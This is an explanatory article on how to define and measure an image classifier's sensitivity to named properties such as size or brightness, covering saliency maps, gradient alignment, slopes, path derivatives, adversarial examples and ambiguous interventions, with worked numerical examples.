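# How to define and measure a neural network's sensitivity to a named image property

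## What it means to ask whether a network uses a property

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a category, such as "gazelle" or "bicycle". People who build or study these networks often want to know which visible qualities of the picture produce the answer. For example, a doctor may ask whether a network that predicts the spread of a tumour from a scan responds to the tumour's size, shape or brightness. The network's input is a long list of numbers that doesn't include any of these qualities directly, so the doctor must first turn the question into one about those numbers. There is more than one way to do this, and different ways can give different answers.

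### Images, networks and outputs

A greyscale image is a grid of pixels. In the usual 8-bit format, each pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 255 (white), and a colour image has three such values per pixel, for red, green and blue. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) starts with a very simple image, a white square 60 pixels wide on a black grid of 100 by 100 pixels. Read row by row, this image is a list x of 10,000 numbers, of which 3,600 are 255 and the rest are 0.

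A trained network is a fixed function f of that list. What f returns depends on where one reads the network. For each class c the last layer produces a raw score z_c, which can be any number. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

y_c = exp(z_c) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The final label is the class with the highest probability. So f may stand for a score, a probability or a label, and the choice matters. Take two classes with scores 2 and 0, which give the first class a probability of 0.88. If brightening the picture raises the scores to 5 and 3, the first class's score goes up by 3 but its probability is still 0.88, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, prove that if a small change to the input moves all scores equally, the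 probabilities don't change, however much the scores move. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered so that every score also depends on one corner of a late layer. The probabilities stay the same, but explanations computed from the scores are badly distorted.

Probabilities also have a problem, because they saturate. With a gap of 10 between two scores, the leading class already has a probability of 0.99995, and widening the gap to 12 adds only about 0.00004. The probability can therefore make the network look insensitive to a change that moved the scores considerably. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but favour scores for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, and *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the choice as debated. The difference between the scores of two chosen classes avoids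 both problems, but a result about it covers only those two classes. The label is the crudest output because it either changes or stays the same.

### Two ways to define a property

Here, a property is a quantity that an image has and that people have a name for, written p(x). (The literature also says feature, concept, attribute or factor.) The most direct way to define a property is with a formula on the pixels. In *Feature Gradient Flow for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Jin, Garneau and Fletcher (2023) studied a network that predicts whether head and neck tumours will spread from CT scans in which every pixel outside the tumour is set to zero. They defined overall brightness as the sum of all pixel values, and tumour extent as the spread of that brightness around its centre (the horizontal variance plus the vertical variance, weighting each pixel by its value). For the white square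 above, the brightness is 918,000 and the extent is about 600.

Even within this approach, "size" has several formulas. One counts the pixels that belong to the object, which gives 3,600 for the square but requires a person or a program to mark the object's outline first. Lu and Golomb (2025), in *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines*, measured the diagonal of the cropped object, which would be 85 pixels for the square. These measures can also change differently when the image changes. If the outer rim of the square is dimmed to grey, the brightness-weighted extent falls while the pixel count and the diagonal stay the same.

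The other definition treats a property as part of the scene that produced the image. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) treats properties as causes: the objects present, the lighting, the viewpoint and the camera jointly produce the pixels. The generating process G turns those causes into an image, so that x = G(p, everything else). G can be as complicated as a camera photographing a real street, or as simple as a program that pastes the same picture of a car onto a photograph. On this definition, an object's size is how large it was, or how large someone told the program to make it, and is not measured from the finished image.

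The two definitions can give very different results. Lu and Golomb describe an apple and a basketball photographed so that both fill the same part of the frame. Any pixel formula gives them about the same size, although the apple is much smaller in the scene. Halving the apple's distance from the camera makes it cover roughly four times as many pixels without changing its physical size. The same problem arises with brightness, because a grey card under a strong lamp and a white card under a weak one can produce identical pixel values.

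Goyal and colleagues point out that a network's output depends on the scene only through the image. Two scenes that yield the same pixels must get the same output, so a network can respond to an object's real size only through cues in the picture. Some of these cues reveal what the object is, and recognising an apple is enough to place it among small things. Lu and Golomb compared the internal activity of two image networks with people's ratings of how large various objects are. They found a correspondence in the late layers, which was weaker but still present when they removed the background. They also found one in a language model that received only the objects' names. Someone who reports that a network "uses size" may therefore mean that it responds to the area covered in the frame or to the kind of object, which need different experiments to test.

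### What a gradient shows, and what a heatmap leaves out

The most common tool for asking what a network responds to is the gradient. For an image x it is the list of numbers ∂f/∂xᵢ, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the output changes when that value goes up slightly and all others stay fixed. For a small change d to the image, with dᵢ the change to pixel i,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) dᵢ

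If the gradient at some pixel is 0.002, brightening that pixel by 5 grey levels raises the output by about 0.01. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses such gradients to make heatmaps called saliency maps. It takes the absolute value of the gradient of a class score and keeps the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The method needs only one backward pass through the network and no labels beyond those used in training.

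Such a map shows where the output responds. It does not identify the property responsible, and the reason is visible in the arithmetic. Suppose that the output really were a function of two properties, f(x) = h(p₁(x), p₂(x)), say the size and the brightness of a disc. By the chain rule, the gradient at pixel i is

∂f/∂xᵢ = (∂h/∂p₁)(∂p₁/∂xᵢ) + (∂h/∂p₂)(∂p₂/∂xᵢ)

The map displays the magnitude of this sum, and a viewer cannot split it back into its terms by looking. Brightening one pixel just outside the edge of the disc adds to the total brightness, extends the disc a little and makes its outline slightly less round, all at once. A glowing ring around the edge fits a network that responds to size, and also one that responds to shape or to contrast. (With a formula for each property one can compare its gradient with that of f, which is the idea behind measures of alignment.)

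The same ambiguity occurs in photographs. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a heatmap for a bird, the Northern Flicker, that highlights its black eye and a red stripe on its head. The heatmap does not show whether the colour or the shape of these parts led to the classification. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls a saliency map an implicit explanation, one that a person still has to complete.

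People do not reliably infer from a saliency map which property a network uses. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe an experiment with photographs that had a caption printed at the bottom, such as a cab with the word "cab". One network classified by the caption alone and another by the object alone. Given saliency maps, only 52% of the participants could tell which was which, about the same as guessing. The study was small (50 people), but it tested a case that should have been easy for saliency maps, because the caption and the object were in different places. Maps may also steer attention away from properties that have no location. In a user study in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw the maps mentioned legs and tails more often, and colour and background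 less often, than those who did not.

### Four different claims

"The network uses size" can mean at least four things, and a toy case keeps them apart. Imagine a network that sorts pictures of discs on a black background into classes A and B. In its training pictures the A discs were large and bright and the B discs small and dim. Suppose that it has learned to compute a difference between the two scores of

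z_A − z_B = 2s + 3b

where s is +1 for a large disc and −1 for a small one, and b is +1 for a bright disc and −1 for a dim one. Brightness here means the grey level of the disc itself, since the brightness of the whole picture would change with the disc's size.

| Disc | Score difference | Probability of A | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| large, bright | +5 | 0.993 | A |
| small, bright | +1 | 0.731 | A |
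| large, dim | −1 | 0.269 | B |
| small, dim | −5 | 0.007 | B |

Size is *encoded* in this network, meaning that someone who saw only its internal numbers could tell whether the disc was large. The output is also *sensitive* to size, since going from small to large always raises the score difference by 4 and the probability of A by 0.26. The label, however, follows brightness in all four rows and never depends on size. A network *relies* on size if its decisions on the images of interest depend on it, so this one relies on size when someone uses its probabilities to rank images, but not when someone only reads the label. When the cues disagree, as in the two middle rows, the label follows brightness, so the network *prefers* brightness.

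Reliance can also change with the images while the network stays the same. Suppose the discs have a third cue, where sharp edges add 2 to the score difference and blurred edges subtract 2. A small, bright, blurred disc now has a score difference of −1 and gets the label B, while a large, bright, blurred disc has +3 and gets the label A. Size now affects the label of some discs, though its weight in the formula hasn't changed.

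Encoding is the weakest of the four claims and the easiest to read too much into. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a small second model trained to predict the property from the network's internal activations. Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to name one of 20 kinds of object in cluttered pictures, a task that doesn't require reporting the object's scale, location or orientation. Probes could still recover these properties, with an average accuracy that rose from 65.2% at the first of four processing steps to 84.9% at the last (each property had two possible values, so guessing gives 50%). To test whether the networks used this information, the researchers replaced some of their internal feedback with feedback from a picture in which the object had, for instance,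 a different scale. In several places this hurt accuracy more than a control disturbance of the same magnitude did. In one pathway, probes could also recover the properties, but disturbing them had no particular effect, and neither did removing the whole connection.

The same lesson appears in research on language models. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) argues that successfully extracting a property is evidence neither for nor against the model's use of it, and *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) reserves the term "functional encoding" for information that a model uses in its predictions. In the disc network, setting the weight of size in the final sum to zero would stop the network from using size, but a probe on the unchanged earlier layers would recover size as well as before.

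A network's output can rise and fall with a property across a collection of images even if the network does not rely on that property. Goyal and colleagues imagine a set of street photographs in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together. The output for "bicycle" would then be higher, on average, in pictures with cars. But if editing out the cars barely changed that output, the network would not be relying on them.

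### One image or many

A local measure concerns a single image, and a global measure concerns a population of images. Zhang and colleagues add a semi-local level for groups of similar inputs. Local effects can cancel out when they are averaged into a global measure. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, note that for a classifier of balls the gradient would be positive on a white ball against a dark background and negative on a dark ball against a bright one. If brightening the ball raises the score by 0.4 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, the average effect is zero, although the network responds in every image. The average of the absolute changes would be 0.4.

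Local results can be fragile. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added a small amount of noise to an image, and the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated strongly even though a person could not tell the final image from the original. They also mention that an important feature may have a strong effect overall but a small derivative at the image being examined, which is another example of saturation.

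A claim of sensitivity is therefore incomplete until it names a change, a range and a set of images. In symbols, for a property p that goes from a to b over a set of images D, one such measure is

average over x in D of [ f(x with p = b) − f(x with p = a) ]

Most of the difficulty lies in specifying "x with p = b", because an image can be edited in more than one way to give p the value b. Enlarging a disc at a constant grey level adds light, while enlarging it and dimming it to compensate does not. A network that responds only to total light will look sensitive to size under the first edit and indifferent under the second. The range matters too, because a network may respond when the disc grows from 300 to 600 pixels but not when it grows beyond 2,000. A finding of indifference also needs a tolerance, so that a change of 0.0001 in the output can be ignored. A complete claim might be that,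 over 1,000 test images, enlarging the disc from 300 to 600 pixels at a constant grey level raises the probability of A by 0.05 on average. The gradient is the limiting case for a single image as the range shrinks to zero.

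## Defining sensitivity by comparing pixel gradients

If a property has a formula on the pixels, it also has a gradient. For an image x, the property's gradient, ∇p, is the list of numbers ∂p/∂xᵢ, one per pixel. The gradient of the network's output, ∇f, is a list of the same length. A researcher can define the network's sensitivity to the property by comparing the two lists, without editing the image.

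The gradient of total brightness is a list of ones, because brightening any pixel by one grey level adds 1 to the total. The brightness-weighted extent that Jin and colleagues used for tumours is less obvious. For a pixel at distance r from the centre of the brightness, differentiating their formula gives

∂p/∂xᵢ = (r² − extent) / (total brightness)

The white square from the previous section has a total brightness of 918,000 and an extent of about 600. If it sits in the middle of its 100 by 100 grid, adding one grey level just outside the middle of a side raises the extent by about 0.0004. Adding one grey level in a black corner of the grid raises it by 0.0047, about 13 times as much. By this formula, "size" is most responsive to the pixels furthest from the object. Near the centre of the square the derivative is negative, so dimming the middle also increases the extent.

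### Alignment

Jin and colleagues treat an image of d pixels as a point in d-dimensional space. All the images with the same output as x form a level set (they call it a fiber), much as all places at the same altitude form a contour line on a map. Close to x, the level set is nearly flat and perpendicular to ∇f. For a network with two classes, the output therefore changes in one direction and stays the same in the other d − 1. Their CT scans had 512 by 512 pixels, so near any scan the output changes in one direction out of 262,144.

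A property has level sets too. If ∇p and ∇f lie along the same line, then near x the images with the same tumour extent, say, are also the images with the same output. If they are perpendicular, a very small step along ∇p leaves the output as it was. To place an image between these extremes, Jin and colleagues use the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients:

alignment = (∇f · ∇p)² / (|∇f|² |∇p|²)

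∇f · ∇p is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and |∇f| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ∇f. The alignment is always between 0 and 1, and averaging it over a test set gives a global measure.

They square the cosine because its sign doesn't matter for their question. A network that lowers its risk score for large tumours uses size just as much as one that raises it, and swapping the two class labels would flip the sign without changing the network. The squared cosine is also easy to interpret, because it is the fraction of |∇f|² that lies along ∇p. However, it doesn't show whether a larger tumour raises or lowers the output.

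A network with more than two classes can respond in more directions. The probabilities of its C classes must add up to 1, so at most C − 1 can vary freely, and the input directions that change the output form a subspace with at most C − 1 dimensions. Sengupta and Anastasio compute this subspace for medical image classifiers in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026). One of their tasks sorts retinal scans of 256 by 256 pixels into three classes, so there are at most two sensitive directions out of 65,536 near each scan. They stress that the result is strictly local and doesn't rank image features by meaning or cause.

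For several properties at once, Jin and colleagues split the output's gradient into a part that the properties' gradients can build and a remainder:

∇f = c₁∇p₁ + c₂∇p₂ + … + remainder

They choose the coefficients so that the remainder is as short as possible, as in linear regression. The combined alignment is the squared length of the first part divided by |∇f|². It can be much larger than the sum of the separate alignments. Suppose an image has two pixels, with ∇f = (0, 1), ∇p₁ = (1, 0) and ∇p₂ = (1, 0.1). The separate alignments are 0 and about 0.01, but the combined alignment is 1, because subtracting the first property from the second leaves a quantity that depends only on the second pixel.

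### Alignment in the tumour network

Jin and colleagues tested the measure on scans of 298 patients, 40 of whom had tumours that spread. For each patient, they used the slice in which the tumour was largest. Their network was small, with three convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image) followed by three fully connected ones. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.681, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Besides brightness and extent, they looked at the logarithm of the tumour's aspect ratio, which measures how elongated the tumour is.

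They also measured alignment along a path. Starting at each scan, they followed the gradient of the output until they reached the decision boundary, where the label changes, and computed the share of the squared gradient that the properties accounted for over the whole path. Finally, they trained a second network with a reward for aligning its gradient with those of the three properties. These are the average alignments:

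| Property | At the scan | Along the path to the boundary | At the scan, network trained for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| brightness | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0034 |
| extent | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| log aspect ratio | 0.013 | 0.0041 | 0.0095 |
| all three combined | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| one random pattern | 0.0000036 | 0.0000044 | 0.0000041 |

An alignment of 0.038 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, which is fairly close to perpendicular, but Jin and colleagues argue that the values are large for an image with so many pixels. A random direction in a space of 262,144 dimensions has an expected alignment of 1/262,144, or 0.0000038, and the value for tumour extent is about 10,000 times that. All three properties had significantly higher alignment than the random pattern (p < 0.001).

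However, this baseline is easy to beat because the random pattern varies independently from one pixel to the next. If a network's gradient is at all smooth across neighbouring pixels, it will probably align better with any smooth pattern than with noise, whether or not the pattern is related to tumours. A smooth pattern without medical meaning would have been a harder test.

The combined alignment of 0.12 is also more than twice the sum of the separate alignments (0.052), so the gradients of the three properties must overlap as in the two-pixel example. But 88% of the squared gradient still lies outside the span of the three properties' gradients.

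The reward for alignment raised the value for brightness about fourfold, while the values for extent and aspect ratio fell. Balanced accuracy barely changed, at 0.688. Two networks can therefore have similar accuracy on the same task but quite different alignments. A follow-up study, *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (2024), acknowledges that the size of the alignment can be hard to relate to a property's importance to the classifier.

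### The slope

Part of the difficulty is that alignment is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how much the output changes when the property changes. One way to measure this is to find the smallest pixel change d that raises p by one unit, then calculate how much d changes f.

For small changes, raising p by one unit means that ∇p · d = 1. Any change can be written as d = a∇p + e, where e is perpendicular to ∇p. The part e does nothing to p, so a|∇p|² = 1 and a = 1/|∇p|². But e does make d longer, so the smallest change has e = 0. The output then changes by

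slope = ∇f · d = (∇f · ∇p) / |∇p|²

(Other pixel changes raise p by the same amount, and may have a different effect on f.)

In *Concept Gradient*, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) derive the same formula and use it for properties that can't be calculated directly from the pixels, such as the shape of a bird's bill. They retrain a copy of the network to predict the property from labelled photographs, and use the gradient of its prediction as ∇p. They usually compute both gradients at one of the network's internal layers instead of at the pixels.

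We can work out both numbers by hand for an image with three pixels. Let p = x₁ + x₂ and f = x₁ + x₃, so that ∇p = (1, 1, 0) and ∇f = (1, 0, 1). The product ∇f · ∇p is 1 and both squared lengths are 2, so the alignment is 1/4 and the slope is 1/2. The smallest change that raises p by 1 is to brighten the first two pixels by 1/2 each. Of these two pixels, only the first affects f, so f rises by 1/2.

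The same example shows what each number depends on:

| What changes | ∇p | ∇f | Alignment | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| p multiplied by 10 | (10, 10, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1/4 | 1/20 |
| f multiplied by 10 | (1, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 10) | 1/4 | 5 |
| all pixel values halved | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 2) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| first pixel value halved | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | 16/25 | 4/5 |

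The slope is measured in output per unit of the property, so slopes for extent and brightness can be compared only after choosing what size of step in each counts as equal, such as one standard deviation across the test images. Alignment has no units, and for a network with two classes it is the same whether f is the probability y or the difference between the scores. This is because the gradient of y is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by the positive factor y(1 − y), so the two point the same way. The slope, however, does depend on the choice of f. When the scores differ by 10, the factor is about 0.000045, which makes the slope of the probability about 22,000 times smaller than the slope of the score difference.

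This independence has a drawback. If f were 0.000001 times p, the alignment would be a perfect 1, although the output would hardly move. Conversely, adding a strong response to something unrelated lowers the alignment with p and leaves the slope alone. The two numbers are linked by

slope² = alignment × |∇f|² / |∇p|²

so reporting both, along with the lengths of the gradients, costs nothing and avoids the worst misreadings.

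Rescaling the pixels unequally changes both numbers. Examples include dividing the red, green and blue values by different constants before they enter the network, or storing the logarithm of each brightness. Which change is "the smallest" depends on the choice of units, and no choice is the natural one. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on how one represents the input.

They also checked how much the choice of formula matters. For photographs of 200 bird species, they ranked 112 attributes by the slope, by the cosine and by the plain product ∇f · ∇p. Each formula placed about 98% of the attributes that a bird had in the top 30. This suggests that the choice of formula matters little here, but it is weaker evidence about reliance, because a bird can have an attribute that the network doesn't rely on.

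When they computed slopes for all the attributes jointly, the figure fell to 31%. A joint slope gives the effect of one attribute with the others held fixed, so it can be very different from a separately computed slope when attributes overlap. In one of their examples, f = x₁ + x₂, with one attribute equal to x₁ and another equal to x₁ + 0.1x₂. The slopes are 1 and about 1.09 when computed separately, but −9 and 10 when computed jointly.

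### Following a family of images

Alignment and slope both depend on ∇p, and a step along ∇p may not look to a person like a change in the property. For the white square, the smallest pixel change that raises the extent from 600 to about 640 is a faint haze that brightens the corners of the picture by about 7 grey levels and dims the middle of the square by about 1. Widening the square by one pixel on every side raises the extent just as much, but turns 244 black pixels white.

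The alternative is to choose the change oneself. Take a family of images x(t) in which p rises as t rises, such as drawings of ever wider squares, and differentiate the output along it:

path sensitivity = (df/dt) / (dp/dt), where df/dt = ∇f · (dx/dt)

This equals the slope along the family if the family moves along ∇p. Otherwise the two values can differ completely. For example, suppose a network outputs the total brightness of the four corner pixels. Widening the square doesn't change those pixels, so the output stays constant along that path. Yet the network's alignment with extent is 0.0033, 33 times the expected value for a random pattern.

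In the tumour experiments, Jin and colleagues blacked out everything outside the tumour, but their formula for extent still gives the most weight to distant pixels. Their random baseline of roughly 1 in 262,144 suggests that they compared the gradients over the whole image, including the blacked-out area. Some of the alignment with tumour extent may therefore reflect how the network would respond if the blacked-out pixels were brighter.

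Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, apply the path definition to geometric properties. They rotate, shift or shear a photograph by a tiny amount, interpolating the new pixel values, and differentiate the network's output with respect to the angle or distance. The result is called a Lie derivative. They set the angle themselves, so they don't need a formula for computing an object's orientation from the pixels. This is a considerable advantage over alignment, which requires such a formula or a trained substitute.

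In tests of 410 classifiers, the more accurate ones generally changed their output less under all three transformations. At the same accuracy, convolutional networks did no better than other designs, even though they were built to be unaffected by shifts. Measures that moved the image by up to 10 pixels gave similar trends, so in this case the derivative seems a fair guide to somewhat larger steps. The approach is still in use, for example in *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025).

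A path sensitivity depends on the path used to compute it, so here too it matters whether the square keeps a constant grey level as it widens or dims to compensate.

### Counts and flat regions

Gradients exist only for properties that change smoothly, and some of the most natural ones don't. Suppose that the area of an object is the number of pixels brighter than 127.5. Brightening a pixel from 0 to 1 leaves the count as it was, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. A common repair is to replace the yes-or-no decision at each pixel with a smooth curve:

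area ≈ Σᵢ 1 / (1 + exp(−(xᵢ − 127.5)/T))

A smaller T makes the curve steeper and brings the sum closer to the real count. With T = 10, the white square has a smoothed area of 3,600, correct to within a hundredth of a pixel.

The value is right, but the gradient is nearly useless. Every pixel is either 0 or 255, and the curve is equally flat at both, so all 10,000 derivatives are the same. The gradient of total brightness points in exactly the same direction, so alignment with area and alignment with brightness are identical in this image. If the edge of the square were slightly blurred, a pixel near 127.5 would have a derivative more than 80,000 times as large as those at 0 or 255, and the gradient would be concentrated along the outline. A substitute can therefore closely match the property's value while its gradient depends on a detail such as the sharpness of the edges.

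Jin and colleagues avoided counts by weighting every pixel by its brightness. They also built their network from smooth parts. They used average pooling instead of max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, and did not use the ReLU, the most common unit in neural networks, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise.

Even where gradients exist, they can miss a response that is plainly there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input:

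f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero. If x is the property of interest, the slope there is also zero, even though reducing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The alignment is undefined there because its formula divides by |∇f|. If the gradient were tiny instead of zero, the alignment would be defined, but it would describe the direction of a response too weak to matter.

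Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by integrating the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. Any other path between the same two images gives the same total but may divide it differently among the pixels.

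The path to the decision boundary in the tumour study also leads away from flat regions, though it can't leave a point where the gradient is exactly zero. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) averages the size of the gradient along a gradual edit. Single-point gradients are still common. *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe* (2025) uses them, alongside integrated gradients, but warns that they are noisy and prone to saturation.

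### Pixel changes that people do not notice

A gradient counts every pixel change of a given size equally, whether or not a person could see it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for very small pixel changes that would make a network misclassify a picture. They found a hard-to-see change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. Across 64 photographs, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or less than two grey levels. The altered images are now called adversarial examples.

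Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. In one network that recognised handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy to 0%, while larger random noise of 0.1 caused no errors.

Suppose an image has 262,144 pixels and the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel is either 0.0001 or −0.0001. Changing every pixel by one grey level, in whichever direction increases the output, raises the output by about 26. If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the output typically changes by only about 0.05.

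The |∇f|² term in the alignment includes the network's response to all of these invisible patterns. Suppose size accounts for 1 unit of the squared gradient and invisible patterns for 99. The alignment with size is then 0.01, but it would be 1 if the network responded to size in the same way and to nothing else. A low alignment therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't respond to size, because a network that responds to size and is easy to fool would also have a low alignment. The path to the decision boundary has a related weakness, because following ∇f until the label changes is much like searching for an adversarial example. The images at the far end may therefore look just like the original scan.

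The problem may be smaller in networks that resist such changes. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) found that as an image-generating model turned noise into a picture, a non-robust classifier's gradients were unstable and uninformative, while a robust classifier's gradients changed gradually from step to step.

The property can also change in ways that make no sense to a person, as it did with the haze around the white square. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* gives an example with white ellipses on a black background, in which following the gradient of the aspect ratio produces a picture that no longer looks like an ellipse.

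The same study tested how this affects a measurement. The researchers had trained a network to detect Alzheimer's disease from scans of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in the disease, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.821. They then altered every test image to have the same hippocampal volume. When they changed the images along the volume's pixel gradient, accuracy fell only to 0.772. When they restricted the changes to images that a generative model trained on the same kind of scan could produce, it fell to 0.530, close to chance. Both procedures removed the differences in volume as the formula defines it, so the gap between the two results must come from whatever else they changed in the images.

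## Why one property cannot be changed alone

The two procedures in the hippocampus experiment could give such different results because a vast number of images have any given volume, so "the same scan with a different volume" could refer to many different images. Nearly every property has this problem. Some also have the opposite problem, because no image exists in which they have changed while certain other properties have stayed the same.

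### Many edits raise a property by one unit

The three-pixel image from the previous section had the property p = x₁ + x₂ and the output f = x₁ + x₃. The smallest change that raises p by 1 is (½, ½, 0), but other changes raise p by exactly as much:

| Change to the three pixels | Change in p | Change in f |
|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, 0) | +1 | +½ |
| (1, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 5) | +1 | +5 |

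The third pixel has no effect on p, so a change of (0, 1, c) raises p by 1 for every value of c. The same change alters f by c.

The same reasoning works for larger images. To first order, adding a change e that is perpendicular to ∇p leaves p the same but changes f by an extra ∇f · e. Unless ∇f is a multiple of ∇p, some e makes this extra term non-zero, and scaling that e can give the term any positive or negative value. If ∇f is k times ∇p, every change that raises p by one unit changes f by k.

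Alignment is 1 in that exceptional case. An alignment of 0 means only that the smallest change that raises p by a given amount leaves f unchanged. Other changes that raise p can still affect f. For example, if f = x₁ − x₂, then ∇f = (1, −1, 0) is perpendicular to ∇p = (1, 1, 0), so the alignment is 0. Brightening both pixels equally is the smallest way to raise p, and it leaves f unchanged. But a change of (1, 0, 0) raises both p and f by 1, while a change of (0, 1, 0) raises p by 1 and lowers f by 1.

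### Averaging over the possible edits

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe the same problem with an invented medical example. Total cholesterol has two parts, LDL, which tends to cause heart disease, and HDL, which tends to prevent it. A person with medium total cholesterol has a 0.8 probability of heart disease if their LDL is high and their HDL is low, but only a 0.1 probability if the levels are reversed. The paper's other figures imply a probability of 0.48 for the whole population. Setting a person's total cholesterol to medium may therefore raise or lower their risk, depending on the resulting levels of LDL and HDL. A clinical trial of one drug would produce a single number and would not reveal that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on the risk of heart disease.

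Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous and consider it misleading to report one of its possible effects without a warning. It is more honest to give the whole range, average over the possibilities with stated weights, or say that one can't tell. In another version of their example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. The probability of heart disease at the medium level is then 0.3 however one reaches that level, much as every edit has the same effect when ∇f is a multiple of ∇p. But HDL also causes another disease in their example, and the effect on that disease still depends on how one changes total cholesterol. So the same change to a property can have a definite effect on one output and an ambiguous effect on another.

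Averaging is common in current research on simulated systems. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) draws a detailed state at random from those that have the required overall value. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) uses the maximum-entropy distribution over these states, which spreads the probability as evenly as possible. With the cholesterol figures, an even spread gives a risk of 0.45, slightly below the population's 0.48. But 73% of people with medium cholesterol in the example have the harmful combination, and weighting by these frequencies gives a risk of 0.61. Two reasonable averages therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether medium cholesterol is good or bad for the heart.

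Weighting all pixel grids with a given total brightness equally would be a poor choice, because nearly all of them look like television static. Weighting them by how often they occur makes more sense, but requires a model of those frequencies.

One can also define the property by its effects. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) groups detailed states together only if they have the same effect, so the choice of state within a group doesn't matter. For an image network, each group would be a set of images that produce the same output. This removes the ambiguity, but it no longer measures sensitivity to a named property, because a group need not match anything people have a name for. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) proves that in some systems one can replace many detailed variables with their averages without error. Total brightness could replace the pixels in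 this way only if the network's output depended equally on every pixel.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) takes the more radical position that the effect of such a quantity depends on the available actions as well as the system. For example, a strict speed limit and better public transport could both reduce traffic on a road, but only the speed limit might send drivers onto other roads.

### Holding the other properties fixed

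A natural way to narrow down the possible edits to an image is to demand that everything else stay the same. This can't include the pixels, since the property couldn't change if they didn't. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, makes a related point about causation in general. He argues that some well-known philosophical arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what one should control for when one quantity can't change without a change in another. A researcher therefore needs a list of the other properties to hold fixed, q₁, q₂ and so on. To first order, the change d must satisfy one equation for each property:

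∇p · d = 1
∇q₁ · d = 0
∇q₂ · d = 0, and so on

These equations have a solution if and only if ∇p is not a linear combination of the other gradients, which is called a rank condition. If, for example, ∇p = c₁∇q₁ + c₂∇q₂, then any d that satisfies the lower equations gives ∇p · d = 0, which contradicts the first. Otherwise, let r be ∇p minus its projection onto the span of the other gradients. The change d = r/|r|² then satisfies all the equations, and it is the smallest change that does. The joint alignment that Jin and colleagues computed for brightness, extent and aspect ratio needs a similar condition, because its formula inverts a matrix that is invertible only if no property's gradient is a linear combination of the others.

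Whether a solution exists, and which one it is, depends on the list. In the three-pixel example, with p = x₁ + x₂ and f = x₁ + x₃:

| Held fixed | Change that raises p by 1 | Change in f |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ and x₃ | (1, 0, 0) | +1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | none | – |

Someone who follows the first row and someone who follows the second can both claim to have changed p while holding everything else on their list fixed, but one will find that the network responds to p and the other will find that it doesn't.

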